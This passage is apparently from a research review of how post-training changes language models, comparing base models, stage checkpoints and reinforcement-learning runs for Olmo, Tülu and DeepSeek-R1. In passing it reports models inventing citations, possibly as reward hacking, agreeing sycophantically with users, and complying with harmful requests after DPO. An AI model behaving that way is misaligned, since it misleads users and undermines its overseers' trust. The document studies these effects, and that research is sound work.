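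The team then tested whether the few large differences mattered. The base model generated the answers, but the RL model supplied the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. A second experiment reversed the roles.

| RL model | Accuracy, base model alone | Accuracy, RL model alone | Base model with some RL tokens | RL model with some base tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8.2% | 25.5% | Over 25%, with 38 tokens per answer | Under 8.3%, with 29 tokens |
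| DAPO | 8.2% | 44.8% | Over 44%, with 280 tokens per answer | Under 8.5%, with 173 tokens |

The replacements made up 4% to 10% of each answer. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' hybrid model, where the RL model chose about 4% of the tokens.

The Qwen Pilot Team concludes that RL steers the model towards reasoning that the base model could already reach. Even where the two models diverged strongly, the RL model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. But a base model that made each of 38 such choices correctly half the time would get all of them right only once in about 275 billion attempts. It may not need to get every one right, but small gains at each choice can still decide whether it succeeds in a realistic number of attempts, as with the ten-step task in the previous section. The experiment also used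 the RL model to find the positions that needed changing, and part of what RL taught it may be where to choose differently.

### One dictionary of features for both models

When a model processes text, each layer represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a small extra network, called a sparse dictionary, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a mathematical symbol or an expression of doubt.

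A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder approximates their activations as

$$a_{base} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,base} \qquad\qquad a_{finished} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,finished}$$

Feature i has the same strength f_i in both sums, and most strengths are zero at any given token. Each model has its own direction d_i for the feature, and the lengths of the two directions show which model uses it:

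$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\,finished}\|}{\|d_i^{\,base}\| + \|d_i^{\,finished}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A value near 1 means that only the finished model uses it, and a value near 0 means that only the base model does.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) applied this method to three distilled R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their Qwen bases. Some of the 100 features most specific to the base model also responded to reasoning, but manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself more often. The researchers concluded that these features probably just recognise the word "wait" rather than help the model check its work. Researchers therefore need to intervene on a feature to confirm what the texts that activate it suggest about its role.

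Ordinary crosscoders are also not designed to find features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model and the rest for features they share. This makes exclusive features easier to find, but the design itself assigns some features to only one model, so researchers still have to test whether the other model lacks them.

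### Adding a direction to the base model

Steering is one way to run such a test. Researchers find a direction in the activations that accompanies a behaviour, add it while the model is writing, and see whether the behaviour becomes more common. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computes a direction for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another:

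1. R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes out its reasoning for 300 prompts in ten categories.
2. GPT-4o marks the places where the model backtracks.
3. The researchers average the activations at chosen positions near those places and subtract the average over the whole set of reasoning texts.

The difference between the averages is the steering direction. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) controlled behaviours such as expressing uncertainty or testing examples by adding and subtracting directions of this kind in distilled R1 models on 50 new tasks. This shows how the finished models work, but researchers have to steer the base model to learn what training added.

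*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine pairs of base and thinking models. The researchers run the base model on the thinking model's answers and note where the two models' predictions differ. For each kind of reasoning step, they train a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, makes its predictions at those points more like the thinking model's. The base model then writes an answer, while a classifier run on the thinking model's activations determines when to add each direction. If this hybrid performs like the thinking model, the researchers take that as evidence that training mainly taught the model when to use skills it already had.

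This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained the directions to reproduce the thinking model's tokens, so the directions themselves may give the base model some new ability. A direction contains far fewer numbers than a full set of weights, which limits how much it could add. When the thinking model is distilled, the experiment also does not test the effect of RL on the model's own weights.

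### How much two opening tokens explain

The October 2026 paper *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* combines several of these methods. It starts from the two-token opening that Wang and colleagues used to nearly double the Olmo 3 7B base model's MATH-500 score. The first token is a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second is "Okay". They found this opening without using any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often.

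To see whether RL produces the same cue, they trained Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO for 300 steps. The KL divergence between each trained model and its base peaked at the first two tokens and then fell sharply, both on the RL model's answers and on the base model's. RL raised the probability of the cue from 14% to 65% in Olmo, and the probability of Qwen's cue, "Alright,", from 4% to 58%.

They also had one Olmo model begin each answer and another finish it. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line.

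| Model that writes the opening | Model that finishes the answer | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

On these problems, almost all of the gain came from the opening. The RL model did little better than the base model when it had to continue the base model's opening.

The weight update is consistent with this explanation. In the last layer's feed-forward block, the top two SVD components of the output matrix's update accounted for 55.9% of its squared norm. The patterns they added to the output matched tokens such as "Okay" and line breaks. This match alone does not prove that these components caused the improvement, so Wang and colleagues also edited only this matrix in the base model, changing it just enough to give the cue a 95% probability on ten training problems. The score rose almost to the level reached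 with the fixed cue, and the model's predictions on ordinary web text hardly changed.

The cue's effect comes from the training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts. Wang and colleagues repeated 10 billion tokens of mid-training with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave a MATH-500 score of 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after the same training on the original text. In another run, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. Starting with "Okay" then gave a score of 0.2%, because the model tended to write an unrelated question instead of solving the problem.

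Only part of this work studies models that others trained with RL:

| Part of the study | Starting model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for Olmo 3 7B | Released base | Released RL-Zero model |
| Scores for Qwen3-14B | Released base | The authors' own RL run |
| KL divergence and cue probabilities | Released bases | The authors' own RL runs |
| SVD of the update | Released Olmo base | The authors' own RL run |
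| Swapped openings | Olmo base | An RL-trained Olmo that the paper does not identify |
| Edited training data | Released pretraining checkpoint | The authors' own mid-training |

The paper's RL runs used LoRA, which uses less memory than full fine-tuning because it restricts the update to each matrix to a low rank, here 64. Findings about these updates may not apply to the released RL-Zero model. The runs also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning on hard problems.

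The paper's results suggest that RL does more on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the Olmo base model scored 12.0% without the cue and 23.3% with it, while the released RL-Zero model scored 35.2%. The cue therefore accounts for about half of the gain. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-14B scored 30.0% with the cue and 26.6% after Wang and colleagues' own RL run. They found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and a gain of only 2 or 3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without one.

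What RL taught the released Olmo model about openings also depends on the prompt. RL-Zero scored 75.0% on MATH-500 with the prompt from its RL training and 52.8% with a different prompt. Adding the cue raised the second score to 77.5%. A comparison using only the second prompt would have underestimated the model's ability and missed much of what RL had changed.

### From a difference to its cause

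A difference in weights or probabilities shows what became more likely after training, but the reason depends on the rewards and on what the model had learned before. A researcher who finds that the weight update favours beginning with "Okay" might wrongly suspect that the developers rewarded the word. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. RL favoured "Okay" because the base model solved more problems after writing it, an association that came from earlier training. The same reward might well have favoured "Chicken" in a model trained on the "chicken" data.

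The location of the changes is no better evidence of what RL taught. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60 in most matrices of the layer they examined, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for changes in random places. The location of the changes therefore depends partly on the starting model, so two models with changes in the same places may have learned different things.

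In many released pairs, the two models differ by both SFT and RL. In the Klear models, SFT changed 99.4% of the stored weights and the RL that followed changed 30.5%. Comparing only Qwen3-8B-Base with the final Klear-Reasoner-8B would show one large difference, most of it from SFT. An SVD, a crosscoder or a steering direction computed from that pair could reflect a habit the model learned by imitation during SFT, before RL began.

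Even for a zero-RL pair, comparing the models from before and after training doesn't show what happened in between. In the PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 8% of the weights had received updates that cancelled out, so these weights appeared unchanged at the end. A behaviour can likewise appear early in training and disappear before the developers save the final model.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which share a base model. A change that appears in only one of them is more likely to reflect that model's data and rewards than a change that appears in all of them. But each model comes from a single training run, so the change could also be due to chance.

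### Recovering training data from the weights

When a developer does not publish its training data, researchers can try to get some of it from the model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Developers typically introduce these markers only after pretraining. Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the opening marker of a user's message and let it write the message. The result often resembled a post-training example.

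Barbero and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They generated a million texts with the model, then used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, to find the closest match to each among 939,000 SFT examples. They counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as recovery. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question but changed some of the wrong answer options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. They conservatively estimate that character matching would undercount the recoverable data by a factor of ten.

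Some training examples were much easier to extract than others. The average similarity to the closest example was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 without it. This small gap suggests that much of the similarity arises because texts of the same kind resemble each other, which is why the high threshold matters.

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the extracted data was useful. They filtered it with Google's Gemini 2.5 and used about 930,000 examples to fine-tune the OLMo 2 7B base model. It averaged 49.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for a model they fine-tuned on the original data, but it scored only 50.3 against 66.2 on a test of following instructions. These scores are weaker evidence of recovery than the direct matches, because examples invented by a model can also be good training data, as they are in distillation.

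The method can recover RL questions too. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a zero-RL model trained from Qwen2.5-7B, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, followed by reasoning and an answer. This is surprising because RL rewards the model's answers and does not directly train it to write the questions. Many of the questions were also more probable under the trained model than under the base model, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Part of this increase could reflect a general shift towards mathematics questions of the same style. Comparing the training questions with similar ones that the developers had not used would help show how much.

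Barbero and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 57,000 known questions, extracted a dataset of the same size from the resulting model, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the extracted data. The second model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

If a model's training data is private, outsiders can't confirm that text extracted from the model is genuine training data. Given only the start of a user's message, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote "Okay, so I need to figure out" and then reasoned about the value of a mathematical expression, as if answering a question. Alibaba may have trained the model on text like this, but outsiders can't tell from the output whether it did, or at which stage. In OLMo 2, examples were easier to recover when similar ones also appeared in pretraining or mid-training, so even a genuine match may not come from post-training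 alone. The reasoning that Open-Reasoner-Zero adds to a recovered question is also new text from the finished model, not a rollout from the training run, and the score each rollout earned can't be recovered this way.

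## Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages

Comparing a finished model with its base model treats all the training in between as one step. Some developers also release stage checkpoints, the weights from the end of SFT and of DPO. Researchers can then give every model in the sequence the same test and see where the score s changes:

$$s_{RL}-s_{base} = (s_{SFT}-s_{base}) + (s_{DPO}-s_{SFT}) + (s_{RL}-s_{DPO})$$

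The arithmetic always works, but each bracket measures what one stage did to its starting model only if each model was trained from the weights of the one before it.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek-AI published scores for R1-Zero, for the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and for R1 itself. These are some of the results in *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
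|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a judge model prefers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
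| ArenaHard (the same, with harder requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The columns look like five steps in one process, but only two neighbouring pairs consist of a model and its direct successor:

| Comparison | Training in between | Same line of weights? | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero to Dev1 | None: separate runs from DeepSeek-V3-Base | No | −18.9 | +25.4 |
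| Dev1 to Dev2 | First RL stage | Yes | +15.0 | +5.7 |
| Dev2 to Dev3 | None: Dev3 is DeepSeek-V3-Base after SFT, largely on Dev2's text | No | +4.1 | +6.3 |
| Dev3 to R1 | Second RL stage | Yes | +1.7 | +25.5 |

R1's first RL stage, which used rule-based rewards, mainly improved mathematics, while the second, which added rewards from preference models, mainly improved scores that depend on a judge's preferences. Because the effect depended on the reward, "RL" is too broad a label for what changed R1.

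Part of the second stage's gain may come from the reward resembling the test. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared using ArenaHard's prompt format. A model trained on this reward should do well on ArenaHard even if users would notice less improvement.

DeepSeek-AI describes the last stage's gains in code and mathematics as marginal. That is fair for AIME, where the score rose by 1.7 points, about half of one problem in 30. But the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in either of the two previous steps.

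The table also shows how a stage comparison can mislead about where an ability came from. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of R1-Zero's training. Measured from that score, R1 gained 64.2 points, of which 62.5 had appeared by Dev3, after SFT alone. RL on R1's own weights added the remaining 1.7 points, less than 3% of the gain. But Dev3 learned from solutions written by Dev2, which had improved by 15 points through RL, so the 62.5 points attributed to SFT include whatever RL contributed through those solutions.

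Outsiders can't run new tests on the Dev models without the weights, and the published scores don't show, for example, at which stage R1 began to leave hints out of its reasoning. Researchers can test questions like this on the Tülu and Olmo checkpoints.

### Made-up citations in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most careful of these tests. It compared the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the statistical analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US case law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers.

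The odds that an answer contained a made-up citation were 10.0 times as high after SFT as in the base models, 17.1 times as high after DPO and 17.0 times as high in the final models. If a base model made up citations in 5% of its answers, ten times the odds would mean about 35% of answers, and seventeen times would mean about 47%. Most of the increase was present after SFT, and the final RL stage added no measurable increase.

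However, the base models seldom cited anything. The share of answers with at least one citation, real or not, rose in much the same way:

| Model family | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The base models' rate of invented citations is low partly because some of their responses contain no citations at all, which reflects a failure to answer as an assistant would. Naboulsi makes this point and warns against concluding that the base models are more careful.

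The registered prediction was that training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. The estimated fabrication rate for obscure works rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the prediction failed.

A second experiment changed only the prompt, which avoided the problem of comparing different models. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the rate of fabrication in the post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. (The second figure was 57.2% before he corrected a fault in the automatic checking.) Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the rate only to about 45%, so length explains a small part of the effect. In the three base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%.

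Naboulsi later added Qwen2.5-72B, whose base model behaved like a post-trained one. Its raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi does not explain this, but the cause may be the synthetic text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which already makes its base models follow instructions unusually well. If so, the same behaviour would appear at the SFT stage in one model family and before any post-training in another.

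Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Comparing the stages makes one version of the idea unlikely, because SFT has no reward to exploit and the RL stage, which has one, did not change the rate. DPO could have contributed, since a judge who counts sources without checking them would prefer answers that cite more. But a model that has simply learned to follow the prompt would produce the same results.

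### Other behaviours across the Olmo stages

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applies the method to the values a model expresses, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. The test contains 43,960 questions, each setting two values against each other. A language model scores how far each answer favours either value, and a statistical model turns the scores into a ranking of 265 values. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, this ranking changed most during the model's own SFT and during DPO, less during the earlier SFT on reasoning, and least during RL. Safety-related values moved up during SFT and back down during DPO.

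*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that RL changed little because all its rewards were verifiable. This explanation is doubtful because Olmo 3's RL includes chat answers scored by a language model. According to the paper, Olmo 3 Instruct goes through the same RL stage as Olmo 3 Think.

The values may also be less varied than the list of 265 suggests. For many of them, the answer that most favours the value is a refusal, so a model that refuses less will appear to change many values at once. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels from the same project, attributes most of the change during DPO to a drop in refusals.

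Three further papers compared training stages of Olmo models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether the models could recall information from earlier in the prompt. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the models agreed sycophantically with users, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied their choices between risky options.

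| Behaviour | Model | Main change | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to recall, out of 400 | OLMo 2 7B | 194 to 58 during SFT, then 49 after DPO | 49 to 48 |
| Sycophantic agreement | Olmo 3 7B | More than doubled during DPO | Stayed high |
| Risky choices | Olmo 3 7B | Probably during SFT | Nothing systematic |

In all these cases RL changed the behaviour least. This fits what the stages train, since SFT and DPO teach the model how to answer people, while much of the RL in these recipes rewards correct mathematics and code. RL can also change such behaviour substantially when the reward includes preferences, as in R1's second RL stage, which raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points.

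The recall test also shows that much of the required information was present in the model before the model could report it reliably. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read this information from the model's activations. The probe's accuracy was already 0.787 in the base model, which failed almost half the questions, and it rose to 0.953 after SFT. The researchers warn that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

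Bangera and Gupta studied a 1B OLMo 2 model using 13 checkpoints from within the RL stage, from step 200 to step 2,600, and had none from before RL. Over that period, accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The rise they report in pass@256 amounts to only three of the 128 problems tested. They take this rise as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RL. But their earliest checkpoint had already had 200 steps of RL, and a real increase in the number of solvable problems would, if anything, count against their view.

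Their evidence from inside the model is stronger. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions and trained probes to detect them from the activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example with a mistake above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing. The score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint. A similar probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did barely better than chance during the reasoning. In this small model, RL after step 200 seems to have changed how the model produces its answer more than how it represents mistakes.

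### Tracing a change to training examples

Comparing checkpoints from successive stages can show which stage introduced a change. If the developer has also published that stage's data, researchers can look for the examples responsible and retrain without them. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for a flaw in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", though it refused the same request without the addition. The SFT checkpoint refused both versions.

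Their method represents both the flaw and each training example as a direction in the SFT model's activations:

1. Find 150 prompts on which the DPO model gives a harmful answer and the SFT model does not.
2. Feed both answers to the SFT model, average its activations over each answer, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The mean of the 150 differences, v, represents the change in behaviour.
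3. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs in the DPO data, subtract the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. This gives a direction v_d for the pair.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely the two directions align:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\|v\|\,\|v_d\|}$$

Many of the top pairs turned out to be harmful requests for which the "preferred" response complied and the "rejected" one refused. The developers had collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them, and some of the grades favoured compliance. To test whether these pairs caused the flaw, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 120 test prompts:

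| Change to the DPO data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 pairs a language model rates most toxic | 3.61% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Removing pairs gives clearer evidence than swapping their labels. Swapping labels at random cut the rate by a third, so part of the benefit of swapping doesn't come from choosing the right pairs. Swapping also made the model worse at mathematics. The ranking was less effective for small changes. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, choosing them by toxicity ratings gave a lower rate than choosing them by the ranking (3.48% against 5.13%).

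The retraining is essential because a ranking always puts something at the top, whether or not it caused the behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* makes this objection to attribution in general. For another flaw in Olmo, the highest-ranked pair favoured compliance and the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusal, but the ranking did not explain why pairs of the first kind prevailed.

Goodfire, an interpretability company where Aranguri also works, tried to predict the effects of DPO before running it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's SFT data. They used a sparse dictionary to describe the preferred and rejected responses in Olmo's DPO data, and predicted that features more common in the preferred responses would become more common after training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features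 changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. The test prompts came from the DPO data itself, so the method might do worse on unfamiliar requests.

As predicted, the model complied with more harmful requests. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B also refused fewer of them after DPO, and Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports the same effect for the Tülu 3 preference data. But these models also refused fewer harmless requests. In Xiao and Aranguri's tests, DPO similarly cut OLMo 2 7B's needless refusals from 14.4% to 6.8%. Calling the models "less safe" is therefore an incomplete description, because some of the change is a lower tendency to refuse any request.

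The prompt-specific method also found odd behaviours that researchers would be unlikely to test for. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) mentions fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 describes this as a change in Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues ran the experiments on questionable fan fiction with Llama-3.1-8B. They tried to prevent four narrow behaviours during DPO, including this one, but only the invention of web links fell by a statistically significant amount. Removing the fan fiction from the DPO data did not stop the model from writing more of it. The SFT data contained a larger cluster of similar stories, so DPO may have strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned.

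### Behaviours that survive filtering

Attribution has worked much less well on SFT data. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on about 25,000 examples from the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think. They chose behaviours that appeared after this training, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, and using bold text. Then they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top-ranked 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

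The methods themselves could find bad data. When trained on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that a language model rated worst lowered it to zero.

The researchers attribute most of these behaviours to SFT moving the model into the role of an assistant, rather than to particular training examples. Training on coding problems alone also produced many of them. Mid-training, which includes the older Tülu 3 data and a great deal of worked reasoning, had probably already exposed the base model to this role. When the researchers repeated the coding experiment from a checkpoint before mid-training, the coding data reproduced the behaviours less fully.

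Readers of the results proposed another explanation, that traces of each behaviour are spread too thinly over the data for any filter to catch. Another researcher questioned the most surprising result, that deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. In a quick replication, the base model used bold text in 69% of answers, against 29% in the original test, and removing bold from the right examples did reduce its use. The original experiments were also small. On a separate test of whether a model acts like a chat assistant, the released SFT model scored above zero 98% of the time, and the researchers' own version only 49%.

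Refusal was the main exception, since removing the top-ranked examples did weaken it. The successes with DPO data also mostly concern refusal: the flaw in OLMo 2, the drop in safety that Goodfire predicted, and the change in values, which Sun and colleagues predicted from the data with a rank correlation of 0.741. Attribution may work best for behaviour that depends on a recognisable minority of examples. Beyond refusal, Bhalla and colleagues brought bold text, emojis and tables back to roughly their SFT levels by filtering individual tokens out of the DPO data.

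### Order, chance and data

Even with every checkpoint and example available, a stage's measured effect depends on the stages before it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this by changing the order of the stages. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and trained three base models on data with various proportions of each group's opinions. All models went through SFT first, then either DPO followed by GRPO or GRPO followed by DPO.

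When the models answered without reasoning first, every training sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and remained strong in the reverse order. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the models so confident that the answers sampled for GRPO were nearly all the same, leaving few differences in reward to learn from.

The same thing could be happening in Tülu and Olmo, where RL also follows DPO. If DPO has already narrowed the range of answers the model samples, a small change during RL shows only that RL had little effect from that starting point. RL might have changed the model much more if it had been applied straight after SFT.

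How much of an earlier preference persisted also depended on the later training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a political preference through SFT and then tried to remove it. A second round of SFT on balanced data removed the preference, however strong it was. DPO on the same data left it almost intact. For some starting models, training sequences that included GRPO failed to remove it with any mixture of opinions.

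Few released models make it possible to check whether the order of training stages matters. Apertus 1.5 8B is one, since *Represented but misread* (2026) lists its stages as SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage. But its base model and data differ from Olmo's, so a different result might not be due to the order. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models are a better comparison, because they were trained with RL from the same base model as the Think models, without SFT or DPO. If RL has a similar effect in RL-Zero and at the end of the Think sequence, the effect probably doesn't depend much on SFT and DPO coming first.

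Chance is harder to rule out, since each released stage comes from a single selected run or an average of a few. In Xiao and Aranguri's control experiments, removing 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs led to harmful answers in 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary. A difference of about a percentage point between checkpoints may therefore be due to chance, even when it exceeds the margin of error, because such margins usually reflect the choice of test prompts and leave out the randomness of training. In the recall test, the fall from 58 failures to 49 during DPO is also small enough to be chance.

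The training data changes along with the method from one stage to the next. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the contents of the SFT and DPO sets for Olmo 3 Instruct. The SFT set has 227,579 examples of tool use and the DPO set has none, while 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations appear only in the DPO set. If a model gets worse at using tools during DPO, the cause could be the DPO objective or the lack of tool-use examples.

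Retraining on part of the data can separate some of these causes. The paper on sycophantic agreement divided Olmo 3's DPO data into its two main parts and trained on each separately. Training on pairs that contrast a strong Qwen3 model with a weak one produced more sycophancy than training on pairs graded by a GPT model. Both runs used the same objective, so the difference came from the data. The result may depend on the starting model and the test. When Bhalla and colleagues applied Olmo's data to Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy was already high after SFT and DPO hardly changed it.

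These retraining experiments all involve SFT or DPO, partly because RL costs more. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO cost less than about $600, a small fraction of the cost of RL. RL data is also harder to analyse in this way. A DPO dataset contains the responses that the model learned from, whereas an RL dataset contains only prompts and a way to score the answers. The model generates the responses during RL training, so researchers need the rollouts and their rewards to attribute a behaviour to them.

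## Following checkpoints within one reinforcement learning run

Checkpoints saved during an RL run let researchers see when a behaviour appeared, how fast it grew and whether it lasted, whereas comparing checkpoints from before and after the run shows only the overall change. Within-run checkpoints have helped answer the much-discussed question of whether RL taught reasoning models to write "wait" and reconsider their work.

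### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

The idea comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which supports it with one example and two curves. In the example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x by squaring both sides twice, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. DeepSeek-AI presents this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

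For the first curve, three experts chose ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". R1-Zero used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. The second curve counts only "wait", which was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at specific points in the run.

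Accuracy rose over the same period, mostly on hard problems. R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easier levels of the MATH benchmark and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

DeepSeek-AI did not adjust the word counts for length, which weakens them as evidence. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and an answer six times as long will contain about six times as many of most words. Liu and colleagues also found that the base model used such phrases before any RL. DeepSeek-AI has released neither the within-run checkpoints nor the rollouts, so outsiders can't calculate how often the words appear per token or test whether R1-Zero became better at catching its mistakes around step 8,000.

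### Where the word comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, looked for the origin of "wait" in models whose training history is public. They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 finished models and many checkpoints, and counted how often the word appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treated the word as nearly absent if the rate was below 0.05 (one "wait" in 20,000 tokens).

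Kou and colleagues' main result concerns 18 zero-RL runs from nine base models that almost never wrote "wait". Other groups had released 14 of the trained models, and Kou and colleagues trained the other four. MATH-500 accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain comes from a prompt template under which the base model does badly, but the template doesn't explain why the trained model does so well without "wait".

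The developers of DAPO-Qwen-32B had presented a case of "wait a moment" emerging during RL. Kou and colleagues found fewer than 0.01 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in the released model, so the case was an isolated one. (They left this model out of the 18 because its developers published no MATH-500 score to check theirs against.)

Other kinds of training gave very different results:

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
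|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning texts, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the one fine-tuned model that did not adopt the word, uses it 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It tends to begin sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so a model probably learns whichever words appear in its training examples.

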